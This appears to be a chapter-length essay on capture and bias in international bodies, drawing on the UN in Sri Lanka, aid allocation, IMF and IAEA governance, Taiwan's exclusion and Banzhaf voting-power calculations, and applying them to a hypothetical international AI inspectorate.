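In the last months of Sri Lanka's civil war, UN officials' wish to keep access affected what they reported and about whom. The government was closing in on the Tamil Tigers, a separatist group that held the Wanni, an area in the north. In September 2008, the government told the UN that it could no longer guarantee the safety of staff there. The UN withdrew its international staff within three weeks, while the ICRC chose to stay. After that, the UN had to negotiate from outside to get its aid convoys in, and it also depended on the government for visas.

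Charles Petrie, a former UN official, and his small team investigated what followed for the *Report of the Secretary-General's Internal Review Panel on United Nations Action* (Petrie, 2012). They reviewed about 7,000 documents and interviewed UN staff and diplomats. The United Nations (2012) published the report with some passages blacked out.

A few UN employees in Colombo, the capital, had started counting casualties on their own initiative and required several independent sources for each one. They documented at least 2,683 civilian deaths and 7,241 injuries from 20 January to 2 March 2009. According to their data, government fire caused a large majority of the casualties. On 9 March, senior UN officials gave diplomats the totals but not this finding. The same officials described the Tigers' crimes in detail, including the recruitment of children as young as 12 and at least one mass execution.

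When the UN human rights office then prepared to publish the figures, three senior UN officials, including the Secretary-General's chief of staff, urged it to remove the casualty numbers and the references to possible government crimes. The office published the statement on 14 March with no substantive changes. It was the only public statement during the final stages of the war in which the UN reported that both sides were killing civilians and committing crimes.

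Officials later said that they could not verify the information. But Petrie's panel found that the UN had verified it to a good standard, in the same way as the information behind its statements about the Tigers. The UN repeatedly condemned the Tigers but largely avoided mentioning the government's responsibility, even though the war and the standard of evidence were the same. Real cases seldom come so close to the test of swapping the parties' names.

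The officials' other explanation was that criticism would put humanitarian access at risk. This could have been an impartial reason. If silence had brought food to hundreds of thousands of people, it might have saved more lives than publicity, with every life counting equally. The ICRC reasoned in a similar way when it kept delivering unequal parcels to prisoners of war. In Sri Lanka, however, silence achieved very little. The UN sent only 11 land convoys into the Wanni, none of them after January 2009, and its food aid fell from an estimated 20% of what people needed to almost nothing. Access had become an end in itself, much as Barnett and Finnemore would have predicted, and officials held to the policy even when they had almost no access left to protect.

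The case also shows how a goal that seems only to narrow an institution's focus can end up favouring one side. Some officials wanted to keep humanitarian work separate from "political" issues. At various times they classed as political the questions of who was killing civilians, how many had died, and even how many civilians were in the Wanni. Petrie's panel concluded that they did so because raising these issues would have provoked the government.

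Money may also have influenced the UN agencies. After the fighting, the government held nearly 280,000 people in closed camps, which the agencies supported for months. Many junior staff and some diplomats believed that the agencies stayed partly to get funds for post-conflict aid. The panel reported this perception but did not establish that it was true.

The UN's silence had causes besides its institutional goals. The Sri Lankan government had used visas to punish UN staff who criticized it, nobody at UN headquarters was clearly in charge, and the Security Council never held a formal meeting on the war. Sri Lanka's Ministry of Foreign Affairs rejected the allegations against the government as unsubstantiated and biased. The number of dead is still disputed. An earlier UN panel cited credible estimates of up to 40,000 civilians, while some government sources put the number well below 10,000.

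The New York Times' *Leaked Report on Sri Lanka Critical of U.N* (2012) quotes a leaked draft of the Petrie report, which described "a sustained and institutionalized reluctance" among UN staff in Sri Lanka to stand up for the people they were supposed to help. Yet UN employees also counted the dead, and the UN's human rights office published the figures. Their professional standards conflicted with the wish for access but did not prevail. The Sri Lankan government used the disagreement among senior UN officials to discredit the one statement that named it.

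### Whether agencies follow need

Sri Lanka is a single, extreme case. Aid budgets allow a broader comparison, because researchers can check which countries receive more than their circumstances would predict. *The Determinants of Aid Allocation by Regional Multilateral Development Banks* (Neumayer, 2003) did this for four regional development banks and three UN agencies. Governments that give aid on their own tend to favour countries with small populations, their former colonies and countries nearby. Most of the seven institutions also favoured countries with small populations, and some favoured former colonies. But the three UN agencies gave more to distant countries than to nearby ones.

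The preference for small countries may simply reflect the fixed costs of every national programme. Even so, its effect resembles giving each state an equal share, which leaves a patient in a populous country with a worse chance of treatment. Neumayer (2017), in a summary published with the data, also noted tentative evidence that politically freer countries received more aid from multilateral donors as a whole. Rewarding freedom may be good policy, but it departs from allocating aid by need, because repression does not make people less poor or ill. Low corruption and respect for personal integrity rights, such as freedom from torture, made no difference to how much aid a country received.

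The World Bank's lending gives more reason for concern. *Measuring Donor Influence* (2022) cites two studies that found the Bank gives disproportionately large sums to countries while they hold temporary seats on the UN Security Council. A country does not become needier when it joins the Council. One of the studies, by the political scientist James Vreeland and the economist Axel Dreher, argues that powerful states press the Bank to lend these countries more in exchange for their votes. Other research the article cites found that developing countries with close ties to the United States are more likely to receive aid and tend to receive more of it.

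These results suggest that common agencies avoid some of the biases of single governments and share others. They do not establish that the agencies follow need more closely overall than single governments do, or how much of the bias comes from an agency's own goals and how much from its members. The remedies would differ, because tighter rules for staff would do little about a bias that member governments wanted.

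### Competition for AI mandates

UN agencies already have institutional interests in AI. In January 2026, Devex's *UN agencies embrace AI as budgets fall and staff demand rises* reported that many of them had set up AI teams while their budgets fell. Much of this work is meant to make the agencies more efficient, and expanding it is not a sign of bias. But a recognised role in governing AI could also attract money as other funding declines.

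Tony Oweke represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (2026), he writes that shrinking donor contributions have pushed UN entities with overlapping mandates to compete with one another. They fight over mandates and lobby governments for negotiating positions that would strengthen their own role at other entities' expense. Some give advice based on self-serving readings of the rules. Oweke says this is one reason governments limited the UN's part in the Scientific Panel to administrative and logistical support.

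This account comes from one negotiator, who names no agency that gave bad advice. If it is accurate, competing agencies can give self-interested advice without meaning to favour any country. An agency that wants to run a training programme can recommend it to every country, whether or not it is what that country needs most. This would probably still harm some countries more than others. The United States and China have their own AI specialists and lawyers, who can recognise when an agency is promoting itself. A small delegation with one diplomat covering several negotiations may have nobody else to ask.

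## What counts as capture by a powerful state

A body is captured when an outside party steadily diverts its decisions from its stated purpose towards that party's own interest. UN agencies that oversell their own programmes also distort their advice, but this is not capture, because no outside party causes it. The term comes from research on regulators and the industries they oversee, where capture is often alleged but rarely proved.

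### Capture by industry

The best-known version of capture theory comes from the economist George Stigler, who argued in 1971 that industries acquire regulation and that it works mainly for their benefit, as when licensing rules keep newcomers out of an occupation. Stigler inferred a rule's real purpose from who gained and who lost by it. Another economist, Roger Noll, pointed out that any regulation moves income from some people to others, so a researcher who looks for winners will always find some.

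Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, argue for stricter evidence of capture. They discuss an 1892 letter from Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became US attorney general. In it, he advised a railroad president not to seek the repeal of the law that created the federal railroad commission, because the commission would come to see things the railroads' way. The letter shows only that an observer with a stake in the outcome expected the railroads to capture the commission, though scholars have often quoted it as evidence that they did.

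Carpenter and Moss set three conditions for a claim of capture. Whoever makes the claim must define the public interest in a form that others can challenge. Policy must have shifted away from that interest and towards the industry's. The industry must have acted deliberately, and effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift. A motive is not enough, and neither is a benefit, because an industry can gain from an official's mistake, a coincidence or a rule that also serves the public. Carpenter and Moss accept that this standard will miss some real cases. They think the case against the former US airline regulator, the Civil Aeronautics Board, probably comes closest to meeting it, but even there they find the industry's role hard to prove.

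The causal condition is the hardest to meet. As Engstrom (2013) pointed out, a claim of capture depends on what the regulator would have done without the industry's influence.

Capture also comes in degrees. Carpenter and Moss call it weak if the public is still better off with the regulation than without it, and strong if it would be better to scrap the regulation or replace it completely. They call capture "corrosive" if it loosens rules or their enforcement.

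Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, applied the idea of capture to AI companies in the United States. They define capture as a policy outcome that goes against the public interest and that industry influence brought about. They listed 15 ways in which companies can exert influence and interviewed 17 experts on AI policy. Agenda-setting, which includes steering officials towards some problems and away from others, came up in 15 interviews, direct advocacy in 13, influence over academics in 10 and control of information in 9. The interviews are evidence of what experts think companies do, but they cannot establish that any particular policy would have been different without industry influence.

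Wei and colleagues stress that some industry influence is desirable because regulators need companies' technical knowledge. They leave private threats out of their main discussion because they consider them less relevant in the United States. Threats matter much more between governments because a state, unlike a company under a national regulator, can usually leave an international body.

### Carrying the test over to states

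The public interest is hard to define even within one country. In ProMarket, Carpenter suggests defining it by the purpose that legislators wrote into the law. For an international body, investigators can use the purpose stated in its founding treaty. If a treaty sets up an inspectorate to reduce the danger from frontier AI, they can ask whether the inspectorate's decisions do that.

The treaty is an imperfect standard for judging capture, because a powerful state may have shaped it. Stigler's examples were mostly laws that legislatures had passed in an industry's favour, rather than good laws that officials later distorted. Similarly, a state that gets what it wants during drafting doesn't need to divert the body from the treaty's purpose later. Before that purpose is used to judge later decisions, it must therefore be shown to remain acceptable when the states' names are exchanged.

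A state also differs from a regulated company because it belongs to the body and has a right to influence it. Some of that influence is leadership. Randall Stone's *Controlling Institutions* recounts how the United States drove a large expansion of the IMF's resources in 2009, during the global financial crisis. The United States had its own reasons for wanting the crisis contained, but the IMF exists to lend in a crisis. A state does not capture a body by paying more than its share or by persuading others to do something that serves the body's purpose.

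Control can also be written openly into a treaty. The United States has about 17% of the votes in the IMF, and every member knows this when it joins. *How legal safeguards stabilise power relations in international organisations*, by Daßler, Heinkelmann-Wild and Huysmans, says that the founders of major organisations after the Second World War also included safeguards that balanced the interests of strong and weak states. Unequal voting rights may be unfair, and the remedy is to amend the treaty, but merely holding them is not capture. A state could still capture a body through its legal votes if it regularly used them for ends outside the treaty's purpose, such as securing loans for allies that did not qualify.

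Members may also vote with a powerful state simply because they agree with it. Suppose 30 governments vote with China against limits on models that anyone can download, because they want cheap AI for their hospitals and schools. China benefits, but this is not capture if they would have voted the same way had China been unable to reward or punish them. The same is true of governments that vote with the United States for stricter limits because they fear the same dangers it does.

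These explanations compete in the case of a hypothetical inspectorate whose treaty requires it to visit the largest data centres wherever they are. After five years, it has visited most of the large sites in China but few of those in the United States.

| Possible explanation | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| The treaty permits it | A clause lets any host refuse a visit, and the United States has used it openly |
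| Members share a view | Most governments judged the Chinese sites more dangerous, including governments with nothing to gain from the United States |
| Staff chose the easier work | Inspectors went wherever permits came quickly, and US officials never discussed the list with them |
| The United States captured the body | US officials pressed for changes to the list, and staff then removed American sites without any new technical reason |

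If the inspectorate had spared Chinese sites instead, the same kinds of evidence would show whether China had captured it. More than one explanation may be partly right. For instance, slow permits could be a deliberate American tactic, in which case the third row would describe a method of capture.

The most direct evidence of capture is a decision that changes after a government intervenes. Investigators would want the staff's draft, a record of the intervention, the final text, and some assurance that no new facts emerged between the two versions. Where such records are secret, investigators can compare many decisions, as researchers have done with World Bank lending to temporary members of the Security Council. Such a comparison can show that decisions shift when a powerful state has something at stake, but it is weaker evidence of what that state did to shift them.

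Without evidence of action by the state, it is safer to call a pattern biased than captured. *Regulatory Capture's Self‐Serving Application* notes that scholars have looked for an objective way to identify capture without finding one, partly because the usual definitions rest on a value judgment about the public interest. Accusing someone of capture can also end a debate, according to an essay in Democracy Journal, because it implies that one side's arguments do not deserve a hearing. The United States and China each have an obvious use for that accusation, whether or not it is true.

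### Delegating to staff

A powerful state that wants to divert a body's work usually needs the cooperation of the body's staff. Principal-agent theory, which economists developed to study relationships such as those between owners and managers, helps explain when staff will cooperate. Hawkins, Lake and colleagues apply the theory to international organisations in *Delegation under anarchy*. The member states are the principals, and the organisation is their agent. The states give it limited authority to act for them and can take that authority back.

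Hawkins and colleagues use "slack" to mean independent action by an agent that its principals do not want. It includes shirking, where staff put in too little effort, and slippage, where they move policy towards their own preferences. Members can limit slack by choosing staff carefully, monitoring them and punishing misconduct, but this takes money and effort.

Hawkins and colleagues also distinguish discretion from autonomy. Discretion is the freedom that principals deliberately grant by setting a goal and leaving the method to the agent. Autonomy is the room for independent action that remains once the principals' controls are in place. UN weapons inspectors in Iraq had a lot of discretion over which sites to visit and how to gather evidence, but little autonomy, because the United States and other members of the Security Council constantly pressed them for specific results. An AI inspectorate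 could likewise have broad formal powers while a few governments tell it what to find.

Under this theory, capture is wrong because the authority belongs to the members jointly, so a single state that directs the staff is using power that the others granted for a common purpose. Hawkins and colleagues describe a common suspicion that organisations become "double agents" in this way, betraying their original purposes to serve new masters.

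Close supervision by member states gives an international body's staff less room to pursue their own aims, but the states best able to supervise are those with the most money, intelligence and technical experts. Rules that let members demand reports or dismiss officials might therefore protect the body from its own staff while leaving it more exposed to capture by the United States and China.

### Stone's bargain

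Stone's theory explains why weaker states might knowingly accept some interference. In his theory, a state's power comes from its outside option, meaning what it can achieve if it leaves a body or never joins. A state with a good outside option cannot credibly promise to obey a rule that badly hurts it, because everyone knows it could leave.

The book's theoretical chapter, *A theory of international organization* (2011), assumes that formal and informal governance exist side by side. Formal rules give weaker states rights that count in ordinary business. Informal practices let the strongest state take control when its stakes are unusually high. The other states tolerate this if it does not happen too often, because the body is worth more to them with the strongest state as a member. Stone accordingly defines a body's legitimacy by whether states take part in it voluntarily.

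At the IMF, only the managing director can propose a decision, which a relatively weak Executive Board then approves. Stone argues that this arrangement gives the United States a back channel to management. According to PONARS Eurasia's report on a talk about his book, his main observation is that the United States "runs the show" with only 17% of the votes. The formal procedure still matters because, as Stone explains in a study for the Fund's evaluation office, the board's approval gives IMF decisions their legal authority. *Formal governance matters* (2025) cautions that research has concentrated on unequal votes and informal channels, and that much less is known about how governments behave on the board, where they rarely vote.

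Using the informal channel too often can damage an international body's legitimacy. Stone thinks the IMF became so tilted towards American preferences that it lost much of its legitimacy in developing countries. But the strongest state may marginalise a body that resists it, as the United States did when the Security Council did not support its policy in the former Yugoslavia and Iraq.

Weaker states sometimes invite interference. Stone notes that leaders of poor countries often find they can influence an international organisation only by asking a leading state, usually the United States, to intervene for them. The leading state wants political concessions in return. A government that needed AI systems might similarly ask the United States or China to get it to the front of the queue. The larger state would still be using the common body for its own ends, and the request would not excuse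 that.

### How much control a state would demand

A simple calculation shows how an outside option becomes a claim to control. Suppose an AI body is worth 10 to a powerful state before counting decisions that go against it. Those decisions cost the state 12 times the share of control it lacks. If it stays out, it can achieve 4 on its own. With a share of control *c*, it will join only if

10 − 12(1 − *c*) ≥ 4.

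The state therefore needs at least half the control. If its outside option falls to 1, it can accept losing more decisions and needs only a quarter. The table also shows two other changes that would lower its demands.

| Situation | Value of joining | Cost of having no control | Outside option | Least control it will accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 10 | 12 | 4 | One half |
| Worse outside option | 10 | 12 | 1 | One quarter |
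| More valuable body | 13 | 12 | 4 | One quarter |
| Adverse decisions hurt half as much | 10 | 6 | 4 | None |

The last row suggests that protecting secrets can substitute for control over the international body. If inspectors could check a data centre without learning its owner's secrets, the owner's government would have less to fear from losing a vote.

Two powerful states may make incompatible demands. If the United States and China each had an outside option of 4, each would want half the control, leaving nothing for anyone else. If one of them then improved its outside option to 5, it would demand seven twelfths, and no division could satisfy both. This assumes that one state's control comes at the other's expense. When both want the same decision, they do not compete for control, but they might agree to treat each other's companies leniently while other countries bear the risk.

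The calculation so far treats all decisions as equally important, but Stone's bargain depends on some mattering more than others. Suppose the body makes 100 decisions. Losing any one of ten important decisions reduces the value of membership to the state by 0.9, while losing all the other 90 reduces it by only 3 in total. If the state gets its way on just seven of the ten and leaves the other 93 decisions to the rest of the members, its losses fall from 12 to 5.7 and membership is worth 4.3, slightly more than staying out.

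If a powerful state gets an inspectorate to depart from its ordinary procedures in only seven decisions out of 100, weaker states are much better off than if they had given up half the control, but the capture is harder to detect. An auditor would find that the inspectorate had followed its procedures 93% of the time. If the seven exceptions all concerned the state's own largest data centres, the inspectorate would still have failed where failure was most dangerous. A test for capture should therefore concentrate on decisions in which a powerful state has a lot at stake, rather than average over all decisions.

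The other members' tolerance of such exceptions under Stone's bargain does not by itself make them acceptable, since a state may stay in a bad arrangement only because leaving would be worse. Barry would again call this mutual advantage, not impartiality. An override in a single emergency is not capture, because capture requires a steady diversion. But a state has captured part of a body's work if the body makes an exception whenever that state's leading companies are at risk, and the state's own pressure explains the exceptions.

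Stone also expects informal control to depend on how many leading powers there are. Where no single member dominates, a few major players share control and negotiate over it. An AI body that included both the United States and China might therefore be harder for either to capture alone than the IMF was for the United States. But keeping everyone in such a body could be difficult. In a model by Malis, Rosendorff and Smith, all members find it worthwhile to take part only if the secretariat is not "too good" at its job. A body with more expert staff could therefore lose some of its members.

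### Whether there is anything to capture

Realists, who explain international politics mainly by competition for power, doubt that institutions have much independence to lose. *The False Promise of International Institutions* (Mearsheimer, 1994) argues that states have no government above them and can never be sure of one another's intentions, so they must look after their own survival. The strongest states create and shape institutions to keep or increase their share of world power. Mearsheimer described NATO, for example, as "essentially an American tool" for dealing with the Soviet threat, and argued that the balance of power, not the alliance itself, kept Europe stable. If this is right, a body that follows its strongest member has not been captured, because it had no independent aims to begin with.

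Mearsheimer also thought that states concerned about the balance of power care more about relative gains than absolute ones. A government may refuse a deal that benefits it if a rival would benefit more. This is a serious problem for agreements on AI. A safety standard might benefit both the United States and China, yet either could reject it for fear that it would slow its own companies more than the other's.

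In *The Promise of Institutionalist Theory*, Keohane and Martin (1995) asked why major governments would invest so much money and reputation in institutions that made no difference. Mearsheimer had suggested that American policymakers deceived themselves because they disliked realism, which Keohane and Martin found hard to believe given how prominent realism was in policy debates. They also pointed out that he had expected that NATO might disintegrate and the European Community would weaken after the Cold War, but both were taking in new members.

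The investment argument is not decisive, because a government might also spend heavily on an institution that merely served its own power, as Mearsheimer said strong states do. Keohane and Martin's better argument is that institutions matter in combination with power. Institutions can supply information, so that governments need not always assume the worst about each other. They can help states settle on one of several possible agreements. They can also reveal how the gains are divided, which should matter most to the states that worry about relative gains.

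Staff can also act independently of powerful states, as UNHCR's protection officers did when they insisted on refugees' rights. This does not prove that an AI inspectorate could resist the United States or China, which would have far more at stake. Keohane and Martin themselves grant that institutions will not matter when there are only two states and their interests conflict completely. Competition over AI is closer to that situation than most problems are, but the two governments still share an interest in avoiding accidents that would harm them both, and many other countries are involved.

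Powerful states have a selfish reason, too, to leave a body some independence. Abbott and Snidal (1998), in *Why States Act Through Formal International Organizations*, argue that such states need organisations that others believe are independent. If the United States declares an American model safe, China has little reason to believe it, and vice versa. A finding by inspectors whom both governments trust would be much more convincing. A state that captured the inspectorate could dictate its findings, but once other governments noticed, they would trust those findings no more than the state's own claims.

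## Membership, votes and vetoes

A powerful state has less need to pressure inspectors if the founding treaty lets it decide who joins, who sits on the board and which proposals can pass. This is formal influence, the power a body's rules give its members. It is easier to study than private pressure because anyone can read the rules and calculate some of their effects exactly.

### Who may join

The most open bodies admit nearly every state. Any member of the United Nations or its specialised agencies could become a founding member of the IAEA by signing its Statute within 90 days and ratifying it. Later applicants need a recommendation from the board and the approval of the General Conference, which must judge whether they are "able and willing" to meet their obligations. An applicant may therefore depend on the states that sit on the board, even in an open body.

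Other groups choose their members. The G7 countries decide among themselves whom to invite, and some groups look for shared values. In *Foundations for the Future*, a study of how to design AI institutions, Stix (2021) gives the example of a European Union alliance on "human-centric" AI that works with like-minded countries such as Singapore, Japan and Canada. A small group like this spends less time reaching a common understanding. But Stix warns that a coordinating body amplifies only the interests its members share, and that its choices about AI may harm countries that had no part in them.

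A values test for membership can serve a body's purpose. An organisation that distributes advanced AI has good reason to refuse a government that would use it to persecute a minority. The test becomes partial when the founders apply it only to rivals. To be impartial, a US-led coalition that excluded China over its surveillance practices would also have to exclude an American ally with the same record, and a Chinese-led body that required members not to interfere in one another's affairs would have to hold China's friends to that rule.

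### Taiwan's exclusion

Taiwan has 23.5 million people and its own government, but it is not a UN member, and China claims it as its territory. In May 2026, Taiwan missed the annual assembly of the World Health Organization (WHO) for the tenth year in a row. Focus Taiwan's *Ally proposal fails, keeping Taiwan out of WHA* describes a short debate in which Palau and Paraguay spoke for inviting Taiwan as an observer and China and Pakistan spoke against. Reuters (2026) reported that a Chinese delegate told the meeting that China did not agree to Taiwan's participation "in any form".

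Taiwan last attended the assembly of ICAO, the civil aviation organisation, in 2013, as a guest of the president of ICAO's council. Taiwan's air traffic controllers handled 1.64 million flights in 2024, according to the Taipei Times (2025). In a letter to ICAO, members of the US House Foreign Affairs Committee (2025) complained that Taiwan has no access to ICAO's technical meetings or to the secure platforms that carry safety information.

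China's legal argument relies on Resolution 2758, which the UN General Assembly passed in 1971 by 76 votes to 35, with 17 abstentions. The resolution gave China's UN seat to the government in Beijing and expelled the representatives of Chiang Kai-shek, whose rival government had moved to Taiwan. Drun and Glaser (2022), in *The Distortion of UN Resolution 2758 to Limit Taiwan's Access*, point out that the text never mentions Taiwan. Days before the vote, China's premier, Zhou Enlai, told the American official Henry Kissinger that the resolution would leave Taiwan's status undecided. A Chinese legal scholar, Chen Xinxin, later argued that the assembly implicitly accepted Taiwan as part of China by not voting on a proposal to seat both governments. Drun and Glaser's publisher, the German Marshall Fund, took money from Taiwan's foreign ministry for a later report on the resolution, but the resolution's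 wording and the 1971 records are public.

China also denies that the exclusion harms anyone's health. In *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson’s Remarks on the 79th WHA’s Rejection of the Proposal*, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026) said that Beijing had approved 18 Taiwanese experts for WHO technical activities over the past year and that Taiwan freely exchanges information on health emergencies. Taiwan's allies say that its absence delays this information. These general statements from either side don't show how much harm the exclusion does.

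Someone who accepts China's position on membership can still find Taiwan's exclusion biased, because observers and guests do not have to be members. Taiwan attended the WHO's assembly as an observer in 2016 and ICAO's as a guest in 2013, when its relations with Beijing were warmer. Infectious diseases still affect its people, and aircraft still use its airspace. China's foreign ministry openly blames the exclusion on the "separatist stance" of Taiwan's governing party. A political position that has no bearing on health or air safety therefore decides whether the authorities responsible for 23.5 million people may attend.

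It is harder to establish whether this is also capture. The assemblies follow their own procedures, and many governments may sincerely agree with China about Taiwan's status. The Hoover Institution describes unpublished agreements, known partly from leaked guidance, between China and UN agencies that restrict Taiwanese people's access. These agreements would be good evidence of capture if they changed what officials would otherwise have done, but the full texts are secret.

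The United States has interests here too, and the House committee's letter calls Taiwan's participation "a matter of U.S. national interest". Before 1971, the UN excluded the government in Beijing, which ruled far more people than the one in Taipei. That year, the United States sponsored a proposal to treat the expulsion of Taipei's representatives as an "important question" requiring a two-thirds majority, but the General Assembly rejected it. Beijing did not take a seat at the IAEA until 1984.

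An AI body within the UN system would probably face the same dispute over Taiwan's participation. The chipmaker TSMC is Taiwanese, so a body that excluded Taiwan's government would lack the cooperation of the authorities best placed to help it track AI hardware.

### Board seats for the most advanced

Some member states are more likely than others to sit on the IAEA's 35-member board. Each year the outgoing board designates the ten states "most advanced in the technology of atomic energy". If any of eight world regions has no state among the ten, the board also designates the most advanced state in that region. Designated states currently fill 13 seats, and the board can designate the same states every year. The General Conference elects the other 22 members for two years, and they cannot stand again for the following term.

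These seats give the United States and China a permanent place on the board but no veto. Each has one vote, and most decisions need a simple majority. But a designated state sees every file and never has to campaign for a seat, while most other states rotate on and off the board. *A Long and Tiresome Journey* (Mayhew, 2026), a history of the board based on the IAEA's archives, shows that governments foresaw this. In 1956 India warned that a board dominated by a few industrial countries would create "a colonial situation as bad or worse than any" before it. By 1969, the United States itself counted "11 de facto permanent members".

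The designated states have more power over the budget, which needs two-thirds of the votes. That is 24 if all 35 members vote, so the 22 elected members cannot pass a budget by themselves. In 1985 Belgium defended a plan to enlarge the board, stressing that the plan kept a "blocking third", without which it thought no reform could succeed.

The founding arrangement has proved very hard to change. In 1977, when Africa had 25 of the agency's 109 members but only 15% of the board seats, a group of developing countries asked for more. The talks lasted until 1999, when the General Conference approved an amendment enlarging the board to 43 seats. The amendment is still not in force because two-thirds of all members must accept it, and by 2025 only 68 of the required 120 had done so. The number required keeps rising because new members join the agency faster than existing ones accept the amendment.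 By contrast, the board approved China's designated seat in 1984 unanimously and without discussion.

Twelve member states cannot stand for election because they do not belong to a regional group. Each group chooses which states to accept. Kazakhstan tried for three decades to join one before the Far East group admitted it after a deal in 2025.

A similar rule for AI would guarantee seats to the United States and China on almost any measure. There is a good case for including them, since a board without them would make rules for technology its members mostly lack. The other designated seats would depend on how the treaty defined "advanced". The Netherlands would qualify easily if chipmaking equipment counted, because ASML is based there, but perhaps not if only AI models did. The IAEA's founders faced a comparable choice when they reserved seats for countries that produced uranium and other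 source materials. Belgium, one of the producers, argued that there would be no agency without them, and Egypt wanted countries that claimed to be advanced to prove it.

The IAEA's members never found a formula for allocating board seats. A working group in 1988 tried allocating them by number of states, population, nuclear power, research capability, source materials and financial contribution, and concluded that relying on any single factor was futile. A later group broadly agreed on which criteria should count but not on how to weight them. If an AI treaty left this decision to the outgoing board, the advanced states could favour whatever measure kept them on the board. They would also be the states whose data centres most needed inspecting, and with 13 of 35 seats they would need only five more votes for a majority.

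### Vetoes and consensus

At the IMF, voting power is tied more closely to money. Every member has the same number of basic votes, which together make up about 5.5% of the total. Each member also gets votes in proportion to its quota, a financial subscription based broadly on its place in the world economy. In 2012, the United States had 421,961 votes (16.75%), and Tuvalu, a Pacific island state, had 755 (0.03%).

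The American share of votes matters most when the IMF changes its own rules. In 2010 the IMF agreed on a package of reforms that gave more weight to countries such as China, Brazil and Mexico. The Congressional Research Service's *IMF Reforms* (2014) explains that key parts of the package needed acceptance by three-fifths of the members with 85% of the votes. Any state with more than 15% of the votes can block such a change alone, and only the United States has that share. It had not accepted the package by March 2014, and the part reforming the board took effect only in January 2016.

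According to *Survival of the International Monetary Fund and Global Economic Cooperation* (2019), the United States had led a gradual shift of IMF quota shares towards faster-growing economies over the previous 25 years, until the Trump administration signalled that it wanted no change in quotas. The other members could not adjust the balance of power without the agreement of the United States, which stood to lose by the change.

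Britain, China, France, Russia and the United States each have a veto in the UN Security Council. A substantive resolution needs nine of the 15 votes, and any of the five can defeat it by voting against it. The veto also covers applications to join the UN. The United States blocked Palestine's in 2024, and China could block one from Taiwan. Amending the UN Charter requires ratification by all five, so none of them can lose its veto without its consent.

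Even if an AI inspectorate had no vetoes of its own, a veto in the UN Security Council could still block action on its findings. The IAEA's Statute requires the agency to notify the Council of matters within its competence. If an AI treaty copied that arrangement, inspectors could report a serious American or Chinese breach, but the offender could veto any Council response.

Under consensus, a proposal passes if nobody objects. Every member can therefore block it, which looks fairer, but objecting alone is riskier for some members than for others. A small state that needs the body's help may not dare to hold up a decision, while a state with good alternatives can. Consensus can also let neighbours exclude each other. Under the IAEA's 1999 amendment, moving a state between regional groups would require consensus within every region affected. Mayhew notes that this amounted to a safeguard sought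 by Arab members, who did not want Israel in their group. The deadlock over board seats also lasted longest when members insisted on agreement, whereas they had passed the previous enlargement, in 1970, by 54 votes to 9 with 13 abstentions.

### Measuring voting power

A member's share of the votes can be a poor guide to its voting power, meaning how often its vote changes the result. The Banzhaf index, named after the American lawyer John Banzhaf, measures this. A winning coalition is any set of members whose combined votes reach the quota, the number needed to pass a proposal. A member is critical to a winning coalition if the coalition would lose without it. Count the winning coalitions to which each member is critical, and call the count *s*. A member's index is its own *s* divided by the sum of everyone's:

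*βᵢ* = *sᵢ* / (*s₁* + *s₂* + … + *sₙ*).

Imagine an AI body in which the United States has 40 votes, China 25, the EU 15, and two blocs of smaller countries 10 each. With a quota of 51, there are 14 winning coalitions.

| Winning coalition | Votes | Number of such coalitions | Critical members |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, China | 65 | 1 | US, China |
| US, EU | 55 | 1 | US, EU |
| US, both blocs | 60 | 1 | US, both blocs |
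| US, China, EU | 80 | 1 | US |
| US, China, one bloc | 75 | 2 | US, China |
| US, EU, one bloc | 65 | 2 | US, EU |
| US, China, EU, one bloc | 90 | 2 | US |
| US, China, both blocs | 85 | 1 | US |
| US, EU, both blocs | 75 | 1 | US |
| China, EU, both blocs | 60 | 1 | China, EU, both blocs |
| All five | 100 | 1 | None |

The United States is critical 12 times, China and the EU four times each, and each bloc twice, for a total of 24. The United States therefore has half the voting power with 40% of the votes.

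China has 25 votes and the EU has 15, but at this quota they have equal power because replacing one with the other never changes whether a coalition wins. Either can give the United States the 11 extra votes it needs. To win without the United States, China and the EU need each other and both blocs.

Raising the quota to 70 leaves eight winning coalitions. All of them include the United States, because the other members have only 60 votes between them. China is critical to six. The EU and the blocs are now equal, each critical to two, because any one of them can complete a coalition of the United States and China, and the United States needs all three to win without China. At 76, only five coalitions win, and the United States and China are critical to all five. The EU is critical to three, and each bloc to one.

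| Quota | US | China | EU | Each bloc | Members with a veto | Winning coalitions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51 | 50% | 16.7% | 16.7% | 8.3% | None | 14 |
| 70 | 40% | 30% | 10% | 10% | US | 8 |
| 76 | 33.3% | 33.3% | 20% | 6.7% | US and China | 5 |

A member has a veto if the other members' combined votes are below the quota. With a quota of 76, China has a veto because the other members have 75 votes in total. Lowering the quota to 75 would remove it, so negotiators could fight hard over a change that looks trivial.

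A high quota protects the other members from being outvoted by one power and its allies. At 51, the United States can pass a proposal with only the EU's support, but at 76 it needs China and at least one other partner. A higher quota also makes deadlock more likely. Of the 32 ways the five members can split over a proposal, 44% pass it at a quota of 51, 25% at 70 and 16% at 76. At the highest quota, the United States and China can also bargain with each other over what passes. Together they hold 65 votes, so they need only the EU or both blocs to adopt a rule that suits them, while the other three members can pass nothing without them.

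The index also gives each permanent member of the Security Council 16.7% of the voting power and each of the ten elected members about 1.7%, if abstentions are ignored. Together, the five permanent members have a third of the seats but 83% of the voting power.

### Fixed alliances

The Banzhaf index assumes that all coalitions are equally likely, as if each member voted by tossing a coin. This assumption is useful for comparing rules before anyone knows what the disputes will be, but unrealistic for governments with lasting friends and rivals. In 1961, for example, the Soviet Union complained that the Western powers and their allies had an "automatic voting majority" on the IAEA's board. It wanted to split the seats equally between socialist, capitalist and neutral countries, much like its plan for three secretaries-general.

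Alliances can change the results a great deal. If the EU always voted with the United States in the invented body, their 55 votes would meet the quota of 51 on every decision, and China and the blocs would have no power despite their 45 votes. If both blocs always voted with China instead, that side would have 45 votes, the United States 40 and the EU 15. Any two of the three could then form a majority, so each would have a third of the power despite their unequal votes.

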